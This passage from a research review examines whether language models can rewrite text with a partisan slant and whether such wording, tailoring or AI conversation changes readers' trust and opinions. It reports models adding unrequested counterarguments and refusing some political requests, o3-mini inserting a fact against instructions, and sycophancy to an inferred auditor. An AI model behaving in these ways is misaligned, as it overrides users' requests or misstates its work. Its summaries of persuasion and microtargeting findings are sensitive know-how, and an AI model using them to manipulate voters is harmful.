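The study covers one small model, and its method needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to users of closed systems. Tam also had the model complete sentences rather than rewrite them. It would be easy to try the same intervention on a rewriting task and check whether the text keeps its original message, but Tam's completions suggest that the message would often be lost.

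### Imitating politicians and their supporters

Stronger models have been tested on a related skill, imitation. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had three leading models of 2024 each write 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump and 3,000 in the style of Barack Obama, about economics and health care. Alsadhan trained classifiers to distinguish these tweets from 3,000 real ones. One classifier, based on the language model BERT, read the full text. The other used only eight measurements, such as reading difficulty and positive tone.

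| | Real tweets | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump: detected from full text | | 94.6% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Trump: detected from eight measurements | | 89.2% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Trump: median perplexity | 65.3 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| Obama: detected from full text | | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Obama: detected from eight measurements | | 84.2% | 88.3% | 95.1% |
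| Obama: median perplexity | 63.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 17.9 |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was usually the most useful of the eight measurements. The imitations were much more predictable than the real tweets. They were also often too cheerful. On a 100-point scale of positive tone, Obama's real tweets had a median of 20 and GPT-4o's imitations had a median of 97.

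These detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. In the study, the real Trump tweets contain about 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain only about 630, as one would expect from sending a model nearly the same short request thousands of times. Alsadhan also doesn't make clear whether the real tweets were limited to the same two subjects, so the classifiers may have learned some differences in topic. The imitations would be harder to detect if someone asked the model for varied tweets or edited them.

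More importantly, the test only distinguishes human writing from machine writing, so a text can fail it and still sound unmistakably Republican. The same limit applies to *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), which found that a simple classifier could separate model-written Reddit comments about the 2016 election from real ones.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to tweets that 1,186 real X users had answered during the 2024 election. For each reply, the model received either only the user's political leaning or the user's nickname, bio and some past tweets. A classifier labelled each reply pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

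Giving a model only a party label often wasn't enough to make it write like a partisan. When DeepSeek's model was told only that it was playing a Republican, just about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican. The share rose to 95% when it was also given past tweets. But the extra information also made the models exaggerate, using too many partisan hashtags and emojis and more toxic language than the real users. It made them write partisan replies for neutral users too, and the share of neutral replies for those users fell from 71% to 13%.

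This suggests that giving a model a few examples would work much better for slant transfer than naming a party, though it risks producing a caricature. It may also partly explain LLaMA-3's weak result, since Lai and colleagues gave that model an instruction but no examples. However, Nudo and colleagues' models were writing replies, which are new opinions, so they had no original message to preserve.

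### Partisan summaries of the same article

The closest study to actual rewriting is *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), in which the models did have a source text. The researchers collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now old, summarised each article three times: with a pro-Democratic slant, with a pro-Republican slant and with no political instruction.

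The models mostly changed the emphasis. On immigration, the pro-Democratic summaries used "comprehensive" and "reform" more often, while the pro-Republican ones used "security" and "fence" more. On health care, the Democratic words were "universal" and "access", and the Republican words were "high" and "cost". This kind of reframing is easy in a summary, because the writer has to leave out most of the article anyway, whereas someone rewriting a two-line comment has far less to choose from.

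Some of the vocabulary has no obvious link to party positions. For example, the most Republican words in the summaries about guns were "find", "abide", "news", "issue" and "rare". Vijay and colleagues counted words without checking whether the summaries were accurate, so the study shows that models can produce two slanted accounts of one article, but not how often both are accurate.

### The slant of an ordinary rewrite

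The same study concluded that the default summaries, which were supposed to be neutral, leaned Democratic. Vijay and colleagues trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. In the case with the largest gap, on guns, the second task was 9.5 percentage points easier, so the default summaries were closer to the pro-Democratic ones. That may be because the default leaned Democratic or because the models made smaller changes when asked for a Democratic slant, and the classifier results don't show which.

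Some evidence suggests that text written by language models leans towards Democratic language. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a comparison in which model-written text resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republican members. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can shift the apparent party of a text without any political instruction. After models polished human writing in response to neutral requests, such as to improve its clarity, classifiers labelled more of the writers as Democrats, including writers who were Republicans.

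This slant transfer is unintended. Across the study's datasets, 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Such scores miss small reversals of meaning, but a model asked to improve grammar is unlikely to introduce any. The classifiers may associate edited prose with Democrats. If so, they are partly measuring something unrelated to politics, and a Republican's letter may lose some of the cues to its author's party when a chatbot edits it.

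Reddit comments offer weaker evidence of a similar effect, and little evidence about deliberate rewriting. Wang and colleagues compared comments in r/politics before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using the same months a year earlier as a control. After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The researchers could only estimate who had used AI, and they treated the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. Those comments tended to echo the post they answered. The slant score counts partisan phrases, so repeating a post's vocabulary can make a comment look more extreme.

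### Do models treat the two parties alike?

Models seem to exaggerate Republicans more than Democrats. Nudo and colleagues found that their models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more consistently. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that, in a social network made up entirely of AI agents, conservative posts were moderately more toxic than liberal ones (Cohen's d = 0.46).

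A likely reason is stereotyping. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models placed the two parties further apart on political questions than people did. A model that overestimates how far apart the parties are will probably exaggerate the slant when it rewrites text, adding opinions the original author never expressed.

Models that lean left by default don't necessarily resist writing for the right. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave open models personas with explicit ideologies and had them take a political questionnaire. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction, while left-wing libertarian ones had mixed effects. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that the models leaning furthest left by default also moved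 furthest right when the person asking was supposedly a conservative Republican. Both studies measured stance rather than wording, and the second covers only six models, but neither suggests that conservative requests are hard to satisfy.

Refusals could still make a difference. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored newer models on how evenly they handle political requests. It also counted how often they declined to help and how often they added caveats or counterarguments when the user had asked for one side:

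| Model | Refusals | Added opposing views | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% | 90% |

Refusals were fairly rare. The unrequested counterarguments were much more common, and they would spoil a partisan rewrite because a comment that includes them no longer sounds very partisan. In the same study, training a model to be more consistent raised its even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4% to none. Developers can therefore reduce uneven treatment without making models refuse more requests.

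The table doesn't divide refusals by party. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared refusals by position, asking 11 models to argue for or against various propositions. The models refused to argue against a proposition almost three times as often as they refused to argue for it, though three of the models accounted for most of this. But "for" wasn't consistently left or right, so the result doesn't show a bias against one party. A direct test would count refusals when models are given matched requests to rewrite the same comments for each party.

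Models may imitate smaller parties less well than they imitate either side of a two-party system. *ParliaBench* (2025) tested models on writing British parliamentary speeches. How well the speeches matched the speaker's party varied little for the Conservatives and Labour, which supplied 83% of the training data, but varied more for minor parties. Translation has a similar problem. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Lerner and Yvon in which models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens.

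## Does partisan wording change what readers trust or believe?

Partisan wording can change how much readers trust a text, but most of the measured effects are small. Swapping single words often has no detectable effect. Reframing has a larger effect, but it usually also changes some of the content, so it is hard to tell whether readers are responding to the wording or the content.

### Milder words in MSNBC headlines

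Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether a language model could make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives. They collected 20 headlines, each with a one-line teaser, from the opinion pages of MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and kept the ten that a group of conservatives trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, then rewrote those ten.

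In the first study, the model could only replace emotionally charged words with milder ones, and had to keep the facts, viewpoint and grammar. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". Even this altered the meaning slightly, because the article was about an executive order, which is an action rather than a criticism.

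The 176 Republican readers each saw ten headlines, with each headline randomly shown in its original or milder version. They used seven-point scales to rate how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how open they were to its perspective. The milder wording did not detectably change any of these ratings. The estimated effect on trust was an increase of 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17.

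A separate group of 100 conservatives saw the two versions side by side and did find the milder ones less biased, but the ratings were close, at 59.4 and 63.1 on a 100-point scale. People reading the news see only one version, so the first result matters more.

### Reframing the same headlines

Three months later, Feroz and Kunst repeated the test with deeper rewrites. They told the model to use less emotional intensity and "a conservative communication style", and allowed it to restructure sentences. In one of the worked examples in the instructions, "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" became "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". The earlier instructions had used the same headline but changed only "lawless" to "unlawful". In the Civil Rights Act headline, the phrase "viewed as permitting discrimination" replaced the flat accusation.

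This time 176 conservatives and 172 liberals gave 3,480 sets of ratings. The table shows how much the rewrites changed conservatives' ratings, in scale points, and what o3-mini predicted when it simulated those readers.

| Rating | Word swaps: real readers | Word swaps: simulated readers | Reframing: real readers | Reframing: simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
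| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

All four effects of reframing on real conservatives are statistically significant, but none of the effects of word swaps are. (The 0.32 comes from a slightly different statistical model, which also included the simulated readers.) Liberals trusted the reframed headlines slightly more, by 0.16 points, and were no less open to them.

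A rise of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale is modest. In the same study, readers one standard deviation more familiar with a topic rated the headline 0.89 points more trustworthy. Still, 0.37 points is a large gain from an automatic rewrite that costs almost nothing.

The cause of the gain is much less clear, because the reframed headlines were calmer, more conservative in style and structured differently, and some also made weaker claims. "Viewed as permitting discrimination" only means that somebody holds this view, so a conservative can trust it without agreeing with the view. The reframed teaser also mentions the policy's stated purpose, to "simplify hiring regulations", which the original teaser left out. The model added this fact, which helps Trump's case, despite instructions not to add any.

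Other conservatives, who compared the versions for meaning, saw a factual claim added, removed or changed in 24.0% of their judgements of the word swaps and 38.1% of those of the reframed headlines. Feroz and Kunst argue that such changes weren't the main cause, because the results held when they controlled for how similar in meaning the raters found each pair. But each pair has one similarity score and readers were randomly assigned a version, so controlling for the score would barely change the estimate, whatever the cause. It would be more informative to test whether trust rose most for the headlines whose meaning changed most.

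The studies also didn't compare word swaps with reframing directly, since they used different people in different months. The gap between the two is still probably real, because for trust, the confidence interval for reframing (0.26 to 0.48) is entirely above the one for word swaps.

The results may not apply widely. They are based on ten unusually divisive headlines from one outlet, and nobody has run the reverse test with Fox News headlines and liberal readers. The participants were also atypical Republicans. In the first study, 82% had at least a bachelor's degree and 30% identified as Black.

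Headlines may also be the easiest place to get such an effect. In *Partisan language in a polarized world*, Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) found in two experiments that describing events in language that supports a political agenda improves a speaker's reputation with their own side and polarizes audiences. According to PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy?*, the polarizing effect shrank when readers knew more about the event. A full article gives readers more details than a headline, so its wording may matter less.

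Feroz and Kunst measured trust and openness, which they distinguish from persuasion. A conservative who trusts the reframed headline may still support Trump's order. The study didn't ask about opinions on the underlying issues or about voting.

### Simulated readers expected too much

To simulate the readers, Feroz and Kunst gave the model each participant's age, gender, race and survey scores, and asked it to answer as that person. They then repeated this with five other OpenAI models. All six predicted that word swaps would improve every rating, which didn't happen with real people. For the reframed headlines, three of the six wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. GPT-5, one of the newest of the six, made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings.

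The models also wrongly predicted that the effects would be biggest among people with a strong partisan identity. Identity made no detectable difference, and people who distrusted the media responded most. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a campaign that had tested its rewrites on these simulated voters would have overestimated the rewrites' effect and targeted the wrong people.

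### The Associated Press drops a label

A single word might matter more if readers see it for years. In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories many American newspapers reprint, banned the term "illegal immigrant" from its articles. Djourelova (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*. Some local newspapers took much of their immigration coverage from the AP and others took none, so the ban affected readers in some counties more than in others. Djourelova compared changes in opinion across 2,143 counties, using 192,072 survey responses from before and after the ban.

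The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) reports that support for more border security fell slightly in counties that relied more on the AP, relative to other counties. One standard deviation more reliance on the AP meant 0.8 percentage points less support, which is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

The ban is a plausible cause. Opinions in the AP-reliant counties weren't moving in that direction before the ban. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that kept the term until 2014, wasn't linked to a similar shift. Opinions on other subjects, such as abortion and gay marriage, didn't change either.

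The 0.8-point figure could understate the label's effect, because the difference in AP reliance behind it changed local newspapers only a little. Djourelova's estimates imply that support fell by about 0.45 points for every percentage-point fall in the share of articles about immigrants that used "illegal immigrant". In the newspapers available to the respondents, this share fell from about 30% before the ban to 14% after it, which implies a drop in support of about 7 points. That seems too large for one label. The AP also supplies broadcasters, so newspapers probably capture only part of the change in what people saw and heard, which would overstate the effect of each newspaper article.

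The AP's coverage otherwise stayed much the same, including in volume and tone. But according to the American Economic Association, AP writers mostly avoided the banned term by leaving out direct references to legal status. Readers therefore lost a fact as well as a charged word, and either loss could have changed their views.

The change in opinion apparently didn't affect how people voted. Djourelova found no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote in presidential, Senate or House elections, in either the surveys or the official results. The effect on opinion may have been wider than the county comparison shows. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (2026) reports that attitudes also became less hostile in places with many Facebook connections to the affected counties. If so, opinion was also changing in some of the comparison counties, which would hide part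 of the effect.

These results are compatible with the failure of word swaps to change trust in the MSNBC headlines. A change of 0.8 percentage points is about 1.6% of a standard deviation. An equally small effect on trust in a headline would be roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, far too little to detect with 176 readers.

### Changing the label or the information

Survey experiments can separate the effect of changing a label from the effect of leaving out a fact. Djourelova's appendix summarises six studies that randomly varied how they described immigrants. In the table, a minus sign means that the milder wording made views of immigrants less negative or reduced support for restrictive policies. The percentages are relative to the average under the harsher wording.

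| Milder wording | Harsher wording | What differs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | mainly the label | −10.6% |
| "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | the label | none in two studies, −8.1% and −9.1% in two others |
| "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal alien" | the label | +12.7% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" | "amnesty" | the emphasis | −17.8% |
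| "Latino immigrants" | "undocumented Latino immigrants" | the information | −6.3% |
| "immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | the information | −29.1% |

Changing only the label for the same people gave mixed results, including one that was the opposite of what was expected. All three changes to emphasis or information had the expected effect. The most useful comparison comes from a 2019 study by Rucker, Murphy and Quintanilla, which tested both kinds of change. Replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" reduced negative views by 9.1%, and removing the adjective to leave only "immigrants" reduced them by 29.1%. But "immigrants" also includes people who are in the country legally, so the larger reduction came partly from participants judging a different group.

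A harsh label can also provoke people who dislike it. In YouGov's *What do Americans think about immigrants?*, 49% of independents were neutral when asked about "undocumented immigrants", but only 37% were when asked about "illegal immigrants". YouGov suggests that people who object to the term "illegal immigrants" may answer more positively when a question uses it. This would help explain why results vary so much between studies, since the same word can push different readers in opposite directions.

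### "Estate tax" or "death tax"?

"Death tax" is a well-known partisan name for the US estate tax. In 2002 the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people about repealing the tax and varied the name at random. Good Authority's *Public Relations and the “Death Tax”* (2008) reports that 72% favoured repeal when it was called the "estate tax" and 75% when it was called the "death tax".

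Even that three-point difference could be due to chance. Krupnikov, Levine and colleagues reanalysed 1,262 of the answers in *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* (2006), taking account of income and political knowledge. The effect of the name was only 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. It was almost zero for Democrats and larger for Republicans, though still not statistically significant for Republicans.

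The Republican staffer's theory was that "death tax" makes the tax sound like everyone's problem, but the label could add little to that belief because it was already so common. In The American Prospect's *Unenlightened Self-Interest* (2004), the political scientist Larry Bartels cites a 2003 survey in which half the respondents said that most families had to pay the tax, and another 18% didn't know. Only very wealthy families actually paid it.

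Perhaps the name "death tax" never mattered much. Good Authority mentions a 1935 survey, taken during the Great Depression, in which 52% of Americans wanted no limit on how much a person could inherit. Or perhaps years of campaigning had already made people think of the "death tax" whichever name the interviewer used. A survey experiment measures the effect of hearing the label once more, and it can't show what opinion would have been if the label had never existed.

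A later poll of 1,241 Americans, described in Eric Schoenberg's HuffPost article *Death and Taxes*, did find an effect. The poll used five different names for the tax, and "death tax" received significantly less support than any of the others, but the article doesn't say how much less. Schoenberg belongs to a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, which is another reason for caution.

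The same poll found that facts about who pays the tax had a much larger effect. Pollsters told about half the respondents either that only the richest tenth of one percent paid it or that it applied only above $5.5 million. More than half of them supported the tax, compared with a quarter of the others. *Stories or Science?* (Sides, 2016) also found, in two survey experiments, that correct information about who pays increased support. The change came mostly from lower-income conservatives and Republicans.

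Krupnikov and colleagues found that about half of the Democrats in the 2003 survey who knew that few families paid the tax still wanted to repeal it, as did 84% of the Republicans who knew. Even so, telling people who pays has had a clearer effect than changing the tax's name, though providing that information isn't slant transfer because it adds content.

### New reasons for the same position

Moral reframing means arguing for the same position with reasons that appeal to the other side's values. For example, a writer who wants conservatives to support a clean-water law might say that patriots keep the country's rivers clean instead of criticizing corporate greed. Feroz and Kunst cite research, including a 2019 review by Feinberg and Willer, that finds this can make arguments more persuasive across party lines.

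This kind of rewriting changes a text the most, because it replaces the argument. If it persuades anyone, that shows the new reason suits the reader better, but it is weak evidence about the effect of partisan wording. It is also a form of tailoring, because the writer has to know what the reader values.

Sides also tested arguments for and against the estate tax that appealed to values such as equality and fairness, but they seemed no more persuasive than the factual information about who pays it.

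### Which depth of rewriting has measured effects?

Of the ways a language model can rewrite text, reframing has the clearest measured effect, but only on readers' trust and openness. The best evidence that word swaps change opinions comes from the AP's ban, but there readers saw the new wording for years, and it also left out a fact. The cleanest test of a single label, "death tax", found an effect of at most three points. These effects would matter only in a close contest or with a very large audience, and even the AP's ban had no detectable effect on votes.

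The larger effects come from rewrites that change what the reader learns, such as by leaving out somebody's legal status or saying who pays a tax. Slant transfer is supposed to keep the message intact, which rules out these methods, but a system that alters the message can still produce such changes, as can a dishonest writer. The back-translation system tends to insert new political demands, which might persuade people better than a faithful rewrite would.

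A better experiment would randomly assign readers to the original text, a word-swapped version or a reframed version, using only rewrites that readers from both parties agree have the same meaning. It would measure readers' views on the issue as well as their trust in the text. Feroz and Kunst came close to this design, but they tested the two kinds of rewrite on separate groups, some of their rewrites changed the meaning, and they measured only trust.

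## Does matching a message to a voter's party make it more persuasive?

Matching a message to a voter's party seems to make it only slightly more persuasive, if it helps at all. In the largest experiments so far, giving a language model information about the person it was meant to persuade added less than half a point on a 100-point attitude scale. Without that information, the models moved opinions by about 8.5 points, so their persuasiveness has little to do with party.

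For partisan rewriting to change votes as people fear, a campaign has to work out a voter's party, write a version of the message for that party, and get the voter to read it. The message then has to change the voter's opinion, and the new opinion has to last until election day and change their vote. A campaign loses some voters at every step, so identifying voters' parties and tailoring messages well isn't enough.

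### Guessing a reader's party

Language models can often guess people's party from what they write online, even when the subject isn't politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on two websites in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They took 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, written by 3,511 people who had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats. They also took recent Reddit comments by about 2,000 people who were popular with other members of a conservative or a Democratic forum. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, guessed each writer's party without any special training.

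The score is F1, which takes account of both the party members a model misses and the people it wrongly includes. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect guessing would score 1. These are GPT-4o's results:

| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A person's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

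A single text reveals little about its writer's party. The combined scores are higher because they use only the model's most confident guesses, which tend to be right. On Debate.org, texts about religion identified the writer's party almost as well as texts about politics (0.742), while texts about sports, music and fashion were much less useful. Some of the strongest clues were names that have become political, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

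These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on a whole electorate. Everyone in the data was a Republican or a Democrat, and the Reddit users were partisan enough to win approval in a party forum. Independents and people with weak loyalties are harder to classify, and they are often the voters a campaign most wants to persuade. But both models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

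An American campaign may not need to guess a voter's party. For their experiment on tailoring in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) looked for personal details that campaigns can find in existing voter databases, and party was among them. Automatic guessing is more useful to somebody without such a database, such as a person replying to strangers on a forum. Either way, finding out a voter's party is the easiest part of the process.

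### Messages fitted to personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words supporting one of four policy positions. Some people got a generic message, while others got one tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, or to characteristics they didn't have. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader, without revealing that it had information about them.

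The table shows how far each kind of message raised support, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading no message.

| Issue | Generic message | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
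| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be chance. The published p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Tailoring to more characteristics didn't reliably help, and party was no more useful than any other characteristic.

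The harm was clearer when messages were fitted to the wrong characteristics. These messages had half the effect of generic ones, a statistically significant difference. If a campaign guessed its readers' characteristics correctly 80% of the time, its fitted messages would gain about 4.5 points (0.8 × 4.83 + 0.2 × 3.12), while the generic message would gain 6.2. This comparison is rough because the wrong messages in the experiment could be wrong about several characteristics at once. Still, such a campaign would do better to send everyone the same generic text.

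Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for the result. The best argument for a policy may be the best one for nearly everyone, so fitting the message to the reader would mean choosing a weaker argument. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or relied on stereotypes of them. Stereotyping would fit the findings of Nudo and colleagues, who saw language models exaggerate partisans when imitating real users.

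### Writing as a fellow partisan

Party was only one of ten characteristics in that experiment. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested party alone in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025). They had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican, using the party's language and beliefs but never naming the party. The messages argued for or against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The readers were 4,955 Americans, divided evenly between the two parties.

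Compared with messages GPT-4 wrote with no party role, those it wrote as a member of the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive when arguing for a claim and 1.28 points less persuasive when arguing against one. Neither difference is statistically significant, and together they suggest that the role made no difference overall.

Two positions were exceptions when the researchers compared the voice of the reader's own party with that of the opposing party. Arguments that elections are rigged were 4.26 points more persuasive in the own party's voice, and arguments against vaccine mandates were 3.69 points more persuasive. Both positions are associated with the right. These gains could mean that the opposing party's voice makes a message less persuasive, rather than that the own party's voice makes it more persuasive. Compared with a message that had no party role, the own party's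 voice gained nothing on vaccine mandates and only 2.55 points on rigged elections, a result that doesn't survive correction for the number of tests.

GPT-4 may also have imitated the parties poorly. Readers correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that it rarely came across as a member of the intended group. If so, the experiment shows that a weak imitation doesn't persuade, and a convincing one might do better. A newer model with some real examples to copy would give a fairer test.

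The same experiment included messages from professional political consultants. Messages from GPT-4 with no party role beat the consultants' messages by 3.01 points when arguing for a claim and by 2.35 points when arguing against one. Using GPT-4 instead of consultants therefore had a clearer effect than giving GPT-4 a party role.

### The same argument in a different presentation

An experiment on style should keep the argument the same and change only its presentation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to this. GPT-4 argued against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one customised to their background and politics. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which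 either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged people to persuade themselves.

The researchers compared the generic and customised messages by computer to see what had changed. The full texts formed separate groups, but when a model reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the groups overlapped heavily. Customising had therefore changed the presentation much more than the argument, although a one-sentence summary can hide smaller differences in content.

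All the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points except the questioning approach on immigration, which had no detectable effect. Customised messages had no clear advantage over generic ones. The study could reliably detect only differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points, so it could have missed a small benefit from customising, but not a large one.

Detecting a smaller benefit takes far more people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model the person's opinion and their reasons for holding it. The other two trained models on this kind of information plus nine other details, including party.

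Personalising added 0.43 points on average across the three methods, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain is small, about 5% of the 8.5 points that the models achieved without personalising. It also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a model that knows a person's reasons can choose different arguments as well as different words.

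### Why do some studies find larger gains?

Some researchers do find that tailoring works, especially when they fit messages to personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked ChatGPT to rephrase real political Facebook ads to appeal more to people with high or low openness to experience, a trait that includes an interest in new things. This is closer to slant transfer than the other experiments because the model started from an existing message.

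About 800 people in the UK rated ten of the rephrased ads for persuasiveness, from 1 to 5. They gave higher ratings to ads that matched their own personality, but the effect was tiny. The rating fell by about 0.03 for each standard deviation of mismatch. With the older GPT-3, the effect was even smaller and not quite statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues argue that tiny effects add up. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 readers. But "persuaded" means that a reader's rating of the ad rises above the middle of the scale. Someone can find an ad persuasive and still disagree with it, so the figure doesn't count changed opinions or votes. The researchers defend the measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but with a correlation of that size the two can still differ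 considerably.

Warning people that a political ad is tailored to them doesn't seem to remove the advantage of matching it to their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) concluded this from three studies of pop-up notices, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages in the 2024 experiment and had received only simple demographic facts, when personality would have been more useful. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the personalisation was slight, but point out that party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have such data, while few know their voters' personalities. They also measured changes in opinion directly, which some studies more favourable to personalisation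 didn't.

How researchers choose the messages may also matter. Argyle and colleagues describe work by Tappin and others that first tested messages on real people, then used machine learning to pick the one that worked best for each group. That work found a benefit, though it depended on the issue. This method uses readers' actual responses, whereas asking a model to write for a Republican relies on the model to predict what Republicans like. Models simulated readers poorly in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments, which is a reason to trust the first method more.

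### How persuasive are models without tailoring?

Language models can be more persuasive than campaign ads and skilled people even without personal data, at least in paid experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised the share of people in favour of cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad the team had tested earlier.

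These figures are shares of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with points on an attitude scale. The comparison with advertising also favours the models, because people spent much longer in conversation than watching a short video. The model wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. The comparison fairly describes what each method can do with a willing audience, but it doesn't show that a model is more persuasive per minute than an ad.

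Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, which covered UK policies, the human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions, and some could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the effect on opinions, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

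| Human persuaders | Their effect | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI kept an advantage until the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

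The likely explanation is the amount of information. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The limits changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so these results don't prove that the claims are the cause. But the earlier UK experiments support the same explanation, because telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

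Some evidence goes against this explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to supply information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive but GPT became less persuasive. For GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

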